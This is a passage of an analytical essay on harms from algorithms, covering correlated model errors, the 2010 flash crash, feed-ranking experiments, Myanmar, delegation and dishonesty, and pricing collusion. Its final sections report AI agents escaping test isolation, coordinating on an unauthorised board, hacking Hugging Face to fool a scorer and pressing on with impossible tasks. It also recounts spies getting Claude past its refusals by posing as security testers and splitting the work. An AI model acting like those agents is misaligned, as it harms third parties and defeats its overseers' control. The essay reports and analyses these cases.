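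Even this objection is not decisive, in their view. Large platforms already show some uncertain items to learn about them, and a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its competitors' algorithm misses. A shared algorithm could also combine the estimates of all the separate ones. In their hiring simulations, such an algorithm selected slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, while an ordinary shared algorithm selected worse ones. They admit that combining the estimates may be impractical, since somebody would have to collect everything each firm knows.

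### Mistakes that language models share

Variety protects people only if the algorithms make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

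Those models date from about 2024, but newer measurements give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. By the same formula as before, averaging three equally accurate forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 is equivalent to averaging 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, it is equivalent to averaging 2.1. Adding more forecasters could never raise the equivalent number above 1.3 at a correlation of 0.77, or above five at 0.2.

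*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the errors had been independent, a vote among fifteen fairly accurate models would almost always have been right. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers.

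Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms chose among twenty language models, about 20% got no interview, and if all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable for the job.

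In a version with a fixed number of jobs, applicants who found work did best under full monoculture. If one firm wanted a candidate, all the others did too, so she could choose her favourite employer. Sending thirty applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. These results support Hedden and Raghavan on jobs. They also suggest that buying from different vendors is a weak safeguard where the number of people who can lose is not fixed.

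### The Flash Crash

Speed matters to the remedy test because people need time to notice a problem and refuse to go on. The best-documented example is the flash crash of May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary.

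Investors were already nervous that afternoon about Greek government debt. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. It could have hired an intermediary or entered the orders by hand. The regulators describe this as a choice about "how much human judgment is involved". The company chose a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

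The program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, and this estimate failed under stress. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In fourteen seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, and the program responded by selling faster. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.

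Nobody could have intervened usefully in the last fifteen seconds before the halt, when the price fell by 1.7%. But the sale went on until about 2:51, so the company had nearly twenty minutes to stop it. Speed was therefore only part of the problem. Someone had chosen in advance to leave price out of the instructions, and apparently nobody overruled the program while it ran. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, may also have contributed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with fraud and manipulation, including the use of large sell orders that he planned to cancel.

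People played a part in the second stage too. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell, and staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew. One firm's withdrawal would have done little harm, but so many withdrew together that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Traders who went back to manual trading could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume.

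The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, but they did not cancel sales made at half price. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers in a pilot scheme, which paused trading for five minutes in any included share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The crash therefore passes the remedy test only for its fastest phase, since a different human instruction could have prevented the sale from running as it did.

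### Finding and fixing a shared fault

Critics of monoculture tend to overlook that a shared fault is easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when firms share an algorithm, hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking, so discrimination may be easier to detect. With many algorithms, the outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

To test a program for bias, an auditor can give it 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. To learn as much about each of 400 clerks, she would need 400,000 pairs, and clerks who suspected a test might behave better than usual. Once engineers find a fault in the program, a single change corrects every later decision. A manager would have to retrain the clerks one by one, and some would keep their old habits.

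A program that makes errors much faster than people do can still cause less harm if it is corrected sooner. Suppose a faulty program wrongly rejects 1,000 people a day, while clerks with a bad habit wrongly reject ten. If engineers correct the program after ten days, it will have harmed 10,000 people. If the clerks' habit lasts five years, it will have harmed 18,250. The program does more harm if its fault lasts longer than about eighteen days, so the comparison depends heavily on whether anybody is checking for errors. Correction also comes too late for people who have already lost a home or a job, and updates can introduce new faults that reach everyone as quickly as corrections do.

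Using another language model to check the work would be of limited help. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

Audits of individual companies can also miss the errors that companies share. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have seldom examined shared errors. Ten employers could each report an error rate of 10%, and the reports would not show whether all ten had wrongly rejected the same people.

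## Separating the algorithm's effect from people's behaviour

An audit can count how often a system does something bad, but that count doesn't measure how much harm the system caused. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) pooled 151 audits of recommenders on YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and other platforms in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad'*. They classed roughly 8–10% of recommendations as "bad", meaning potentially harmful, but did not claim that these recommendations hurt anybody. The figure also doesn't show what people would have seen without the recommenders, which added no misinformation if the same users would have found just as much by themselves.

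### Compared with what

Suppose a woman's ranked feed shows her six false health stories a month. A feed of the newest posts from accounts she follows would show her eight, because her cousin posts a lot. A human editor would let one through. Without the platform, she would hear two from friends. The ranked feed therefore exposes her to two fewer false stories a month than a chronological feed would, five more than an editor would, and four more than she would hear without the platform.

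All three answers are correct, but each suits a different decision. A legislator who wants to make platforms offer an unranked feed needs the first. A publisher considering replacing editors with software needs the second, and a parent deciding whether a child should have an account needs the third.

A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and earlier rankings may already have influenced whom the user follows, so it is not a neutral baseline for measuring the algorithm's effect.

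Experiments on individual users can also miss any effect the algorithm has by changing what people write. These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. Politicians who write uncivil posts for attention will keep writing them, and a volunteer who switches to a chronological feed will still read some of them.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Researchers ran the largest early tests with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts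 from moderate friends. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that cut the content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably.

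These results show that removing ranking for three months had no detectable political effect on people who had already used ranked feeds for years. That is a narrower finding than some people took it to be, since it doesn't establish that ranking has no political effect. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. If the extra untrustworthy content made people more hostile and the drop in incivility made them less hostile, the two effects could have cancelled out.

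### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching users both to and from X's ranked feed. The researchers recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. About 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. 4,965 people finished the study.

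This design amounts to two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed measures the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the ranked feed measures the effect of turning it off. The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the first experiment.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
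|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

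None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarisation, and those estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. People apparently changed their minds about inflation, immigration or Ukraine without switching parties or coming to dislike their political opponents more.

The results for switching the algorithm on come from the 1,206 of 4,965 participants who started on the chronological feed. Each arm had about 600 people, so a difference of 5.5 points amounts to about 33 people. Most of the confidence intervals start below one point, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates. However, an index combining all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations, and chance would produce a difference that large only about four times in a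 thousand. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and Independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the two effects differ in size. On the Trump question alone, they might not. The rise of 5.5 points is 4.5 points larger than the fall of 1.0, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error for that difference at about 5.4. The combined index is stronger evidence of a difference. If turning the algorithm off simply undid the effect of turning it on, the index should have fallen by 0.12. It rose by 0.02, and the gap between those two figures is well outside the margin of error.

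### What people keep when they leave the ranked feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. The ranked feed shows her five political activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. When she goes back to the chronological feed, the activists supply 50 of its 150 daily posts, so a third of what she sees is still there because of the algorithm.

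The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts. The researchers also looked at what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. In that feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for people assigned to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Participants who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

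This could also explain the Meta results, because volunteers who left the ranked feed in 2020 kept the lists of friends and pages they had built up while using it.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned people's feeds but not the accounts they followed. Someone might follow conservative activists because their opinions had already shifted. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but the researchers accept that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it.

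If the explanation is right, nobody can fully separate the algorithm's effect from people's behaviour. A user chooses to follow an activist, but the ranker determines which activists she comes across. Comparing the two feeds on a single day would attribute every post from the activists she follows to her own choice.

### The objective or the owner

X's ranked feed leaned to the right in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first hundred posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed. In the ranked feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, liberal posts were about 3% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The slant might reflect the wishes of Elon Musk, who had bought the platform the year before, or it might come from an objective that rewards whatever gets a response.

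Several facts suggest that the ranker's objective is the explanation. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which is consistent with software optimised for engagement. The ranker promoted activists from both camps by similar amounts and demoted news outlets from both. Musk didn't endorse Trump until a year after the experiment. The study of about two million Twitter users, which found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, also predates his purchase of the company.

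None of this rules out Musk's influence as owner. Earlier versions of the code reportedly favoured his own posts, and a company can change its ranker during an experiment without telling anyone. A rightward tendency that predates him could also have grown stronger under him. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on the owner's preferences. To settle the question, someone would have to run a second ranker on the same posts, with the same objective but no input from the owner, and compare the two feeds.

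William Brady and colleagues built their own rankers for an experiment on another platform, the social network Bluesky, whose open design lets outsiders write their own feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, gave less prominence to politically extreme accounts that engagement-based rankers tend to amplify.

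According to an online summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed contained 13–17% more toxic content than the chronological one and, after the election, up to 79% more moral outrage. It also raised people's estimates of how much partisans disliked one another by about four points, but had no detectable effect on how extreme their own positions were. No owner influenced this ranker, so an engagement objective can apparently make a feed more hostile without anybody wanting it to. That supports a pass on the cause test for hostility. It doesn't settle where X's conservative slant came from, since toxicity and outrage aren't specific to one party.

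### Moving hostile posts up and down

Other researchers leave the platform's ranker running and rearrange what it produces. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025. Their 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some volunteers and added more of them for others.

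Volunteers who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a hundred-degree scale than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties. However, the intervals around both estimates almost reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). The effects were also oddly similar in size, given that one group saw 91% less of this content and the other only 23% more. Answers to questions placed in the feed showed anger rising or falling by about five points out of a hundred, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant emotional effect.

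The experiment shows that hostile posts can make readers more hostile, but not how many of those posts were in their feeds because of X's ranking objective. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. An engagement ranker might therefore spread flagged posts mainly by showing people more political posts in general. Milli and colleagues found that the ranker favoured angry posts more strongly, though they measured this differently and studied an earlier version of the ranker.

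Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension controlled the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. Each person got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third added news from credible sources.

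On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and users reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because the extension didn't work in phone apps and because people would start tailoring their posts to the new ranking. That is plausible, but an experiment on individual users can't confirm it.

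The effect on use varied by platform, with people spending 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So at least on X, the platform's own ranking was not the best available even for holding attention, and the company could have made the feed slightly less divisive without reducing the time people spent on the site.

### No platform, or a human editor

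Studies of people who stop using a platform find somewhat different effects. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts during the 2022 French presidential election. Pooled with earlier, similar studies, its results indicate that leaving raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations but reduces knowledge of the news. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, whereas changing the order of the feed in 2020 did not.

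The difference is unsurprising because people who deactivate an account also lose the friends, groups and pages they had chosen. For the same reason, these studies provide little evidence about ranking. Part of the effect may also come from what people do with the free time.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports a field experiment on a German news website. Some readers saw articles that a human editor had picked for everyone, while others saw an algorithm's personalised recommendations. On average the algorithm got more clicks. The editor did better with readers about whom the site had little data, and an earlier version of the paper found that the editor also did better when news was breaking. This makes sense, because an editor can tell that an earthquake is important before anyone has clicked on it. The researchers calculated that using the editor and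 the algorithm where each works best could raise clicks by up to 13%.

The earlier version also reported that personalised recommendations narrowed the range of what people read, and that readers with more extreme political views responded to them more. Both findings concern what readers see, which the comparison with human editors keeps fixed. But the experiment scored the editor and the algorithm by clicks, so it doesn't show which left readers better informed. An editor at a news site also starts from articles that journalists have already checked, which makes the job much easier than choosing from everything on Facebook would be.

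### Five hundred simulated users

Even if feeds did no ranking, people might still sort themselves into camps and reward extreme voices. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, studied this with a simulated platform. Its 500 users were copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each with a persona based on a respondent to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

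The users sorted strongly by party. The E–I index, which is the number of links between camps minus the number within them, divided by the total, averaged −0.84. This means that about 92 of every 100 links joined users on the same side. Attention also became very unequal. A tenth of the posts received 90% of reposts, and the Gini coefficient for reposts, which is 0 when all recipients get the same amount and 1 when one gets everything, was 0.94. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

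Larooij and Törnberg's basic model contains a recommendation algorithm, so it doesn't support their conclusion that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. The program drew the strangers' posts from those with high engagement, which amounts to a crude popularity ranking.

A better test is the version in which the strangers' posts appeared in order of time:

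| | Basic model | Chronological version |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Sorting by party | Strong | About as strong |
| Link between extremity and influence | Weak | Stronger |

In this simulation, popularity ranking caused much of the concentration but little of the sorting, which came from users' own decisions about whom to follow. The stronger link between extremity and influence is harder to explain. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary.

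GPT-4o-mini made the users' decisions, and it may have learned an exaggerated idea of how partisans behave. If so, the sorting could come from the language model rather than from how people behave. Two other language models produced similar patterns in the basic simulation, but they may share the same stereotypes. The researchers also tried a feed that favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning. It weakened the link between extremity and influence and reduced sorting a little, to an index of −0.74, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

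Simulation studies differ on how much ranking matters. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title with a different model. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) suggests one reason why. In its simulations, switching from chronological order to a popularity ranking made no detectable difference on a platform built like Reddit and slightly improved the quality of what spread on one built like Twitter. On a platform built like TikTok, where any post can reach any user, a few posts got nearly all the attention and their quality hardly mattered. If real platforms behave this way, a result from Facebook may not hold for TikTok, even if both use the same objective.

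### Facebook in Myanmar

The experiments cover mild effects on volunteers in rich countries. The worst harm attributed to a feed took place in Myanmar, where nobody ran an experiment. In August 2017 the army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that at least 10,000 people had probably died. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also judged the company's response slow and ineffective.

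Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. In 2018, BSR also concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence, but added that nobody fully understood how posts related to harm offline.

Much of the hatred was organised. *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that the Myanmar military had put as many as 700 people to work on a covert campaign. They set up pages about pop stars and other harmless subjects, built large audiences, and then used the pages to spread abuse and false stories about Muslims. A group of military-linked pages and accounts that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers.

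There may be no answer to the question of what share of the harm was due to the ranker and what share to the soldiers. An invented example shows why. Its figures are the number of people, in thousands, who see a hateful rumour.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10 | 20 |
| Military campaign | 100 | 300 |

Without ranking or the campaign, 10,000 people see the rumour. Ranking alone adds 10,000 and the campaign alone adds 90,000, but together they add 290,000. The extra 190,000 see the rumour only because both are present. This might happen if the soldiers write posts that get many comments and the ranker promotes posts with many comments. Any division of those 190,000 readers between the two causes is arbitrary, but we can still say what each remedy would achieve. A chronological feed would cut the audience from 300,000 to 100,000, and stopping the campaign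 would cut it to 20,000.

The real figures could be quite different. Ranking might have added little if the pages' own followers made up nearly the whole audience, but a great deal if most readers saw the posts because strangers had commented on them. The UN mission asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in particular countries.

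Even if ranking greatly enlarged the audience, the case mostly fails the four tests. Murder and expulsion are very old harms. The soldiers wanted people to hate the Rohingya, so the harm had a familiar human cause. Activists had warned Facebook about incitement in Myanmar for years before 2017, and Reuters reported that the company had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese in 2015. Once managers understood the warnings, they were choosing to leave the ranker unchanged and the language unmonitored. People in both the army and the company could therefore be blamed, and hiring more reviewers was a remedy that needed no new technology.

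## When people give machines goals instead of instructions

The soldiers who spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook had to make up the false stories themselves. Someone who gives a machine a goal can leave that sort of work to the machine, and may never have to think about it. *Delegation by goal* means telling a machine what result to achieve and letting it choose how. A landlord who tells an assistant to add 8% to the rent of flat 4 must have that act in mind. If he tells a program to earn as much as possible from the building, it might keep some flats empty until would-be tenants get desperate. The landlord may have expected this, suspected it and not asked, or never thought of it, and his instruction would be the same in each case.

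### Ten rolls of a die

People sometimes pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to think of themselves as liars. This suggests they would lie more if a machine let them profit from a lie without stating it themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, totalling 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

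In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the die rolls themselves and three groups reported through a machine. The first machine group wrote a rule for each number, such as what to report when the die shows a 1. The second chose which of three sets of example reports the machine should learn from: honest ones, somewhat inflated ones, or all sixes. The third turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A simple program then picked rolls at random and altered them until the total matched the dial's setting, so nobody in this group had to say which rolls to falsify. In the second experiment, with 801 people, using the machine was optional. About half of those offered it accepted, whichever of the three methods it used, and their honesty was much the same as in the first experiment.

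| How people reported | Honest | Honest if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% | almost none |
| By writing rules | about 75% | almost none |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% | 33% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% | 14% |

The simple arithmetic in the last column makes the bottom row less shocking than it looks. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. The setting next to it counted as cheating, although it was worth only about four cents if the steps were equal. People who turned the dial at random would have chosen the honest setting about as often as the participants did.

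There is better evidence at the maximum-profit end of the dial. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated using the dial set it to maximum profit. That is at least 28% of the whole group, twice what random choice would produce. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

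The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has stated the lie outright, so vagueness can't explain this part of the effect. Perhaps people mind a lie less when a machine reports it for them, or perhaps writing one rule feels like telling one lie rather than several.

A separate group of people mostly predicted correctly how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave, so the participants who chose the all-sixes examples probably knew what they were asking for. Their lies therefore fail the cause test, because somebody wanted them, and using the machine only meant that these participants didn't have to spell the lies out.

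### Asking a person and asking a chatbot

People can instruct a chatbot in ordinary language, as they would an employee, so Köbis and colleagues could compare the two directly. They had 390 people each write one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people.

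The agents differed much more. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus of up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so honesty could cost them money. People and GPT-4 both followed nearly all the honest instructions. When the writer wanted the maximum, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and GPT-4 received those meant for people, so differences in wording didn't cause it.

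In a second version, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it as tax, which went to the Red Cross. When asked to cheat fully by declaring no income, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. In this version people did want slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The researchers had discarded 257 participants whose instructions made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task, so the two-point difference deserves some caution.

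Machines that comply more readily than people do can increase dishonesty even if their users are no more dishonest than before. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 writers (14%) asked the machine to cheat fully. At that rate, 1,000 people would make about 141 such requests. Human agents would carry out 59 of them, and GPT-4 would carry out 131.

These results come from old models. The main comparison used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. In January 2025 the researchers repeated the test with an earlier version of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three complied with 98%.

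### Spies, landlords and learned prices

Outside the laboratory, people contribute very different amounts to what their machines do. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people approved the main steps. A few of the break-ins succeeded. This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders have had little means of checking it.

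The spies knew what they wanted and from whom, so the harm fails the cause test as clearly as a burglary would. But the same work would once have taken a team of skilled hackers, who would all have had a fair idea of what they were doing. Claude was trained to refuse such requests, but the spies got round this by claiming to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the job into small tasks that each looked harmless. The company that gave its editors a script had divided the work in much the same way, so that nobody had to judge the whole.

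With pricing software, people choose the goal and may know little about how the program reaches it. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program whose sellers promoted it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". They say it engaged in unlawful price fixing, while their own institute says "allegedly". The American government sued the program's maker, RealPage, in 2024, arguing that competing landlords were feeding the program private data about their rents. A landlord who shares such data can at least guess that his competitors are getting advice from the same program.

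It is harder to find anyone who knows about any collusion when each firm has its own pricing program and the programs learn separately. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two such programs competing to sell similar products. In every round, each program chose one of fifteen prices, based only on what both had charged in the round before. Each kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price after every pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each usually picked the price with the highest estimate, but at first it often tried one at random. The programs couldn't communicate, and neither had any instruction to cooperate.

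With costs of 1, ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where profits ended up between these two points:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion, and it averaged about 0.85 in the basic set-up. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a cartel do, so the rival lowered its price in the next round. Over several rounds, both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels.

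The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds take almost a year, though a firm could train its program in a simulated market first. The gain fell as competitors joined, to about 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Evidence from real markets is less clear, because firms facing the same costs also change their prices together. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development mentions German petrol stations that came under scrutiny because their pricing programs seemed to change prices in step with nearby competitors.

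Overcharging of this kind failed the harm test in the example of the two hotels. But it passes the cause test if the managers wanted only profit and didn't foresee the collusion, because they gave the programs an earnings goal and the programs found that colluding was a way to meet it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each test ran on an agent, a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got round both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

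METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable.

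Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would reject any answer they had not reached by the intended route. The break-in was useless even for raising their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

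The tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible. An employee can tell a manager that a task is impossible, but the agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

People had still made the incident more likely. They set a hacking test, ran it with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and did not turn on the software that monitors agents' thinking. They also had warnings. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation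 did not need to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face passes the cause test fairly well, because apparently nobody wanted or foresaw it. The result is more doubtful for agents breaking out of their tests in general, because some of OpenAI's staff knew by the end of June that this was happening. Whether the law should treat the company as having done what its agents did is a separate question.

### What a refusal is worth

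The human agents in the die-roll study turned down more than half of the requests for full cheating. Refusals matter most when a scheme needs several people. If a fraud needs five accomplices and each independently has a 42% chance of agreeing, as in that study, all five will agree about 1.3% of the time. Five machines that each independently have a 93% chance of complying will all comply about 70% of the time. If they are copies of one model and react alike, the figure is closer to 93%.

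This comparison makes people look better than they are. Fraudsters don't choose accomplices at random, and an employee who could lose his job may be less willing to refuse than a stranger who could lose 50 cents.

A person who refuses also gives the boss information. If the landlord's assistant objects to keeping flats empty while families look for homes, the landlord can no longer claim that the objection never occurred to him. The assistant might also warn the tenants. Wijk and colleagues had all the transcripts from the agents at OpenAI searched, and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human but none tried. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

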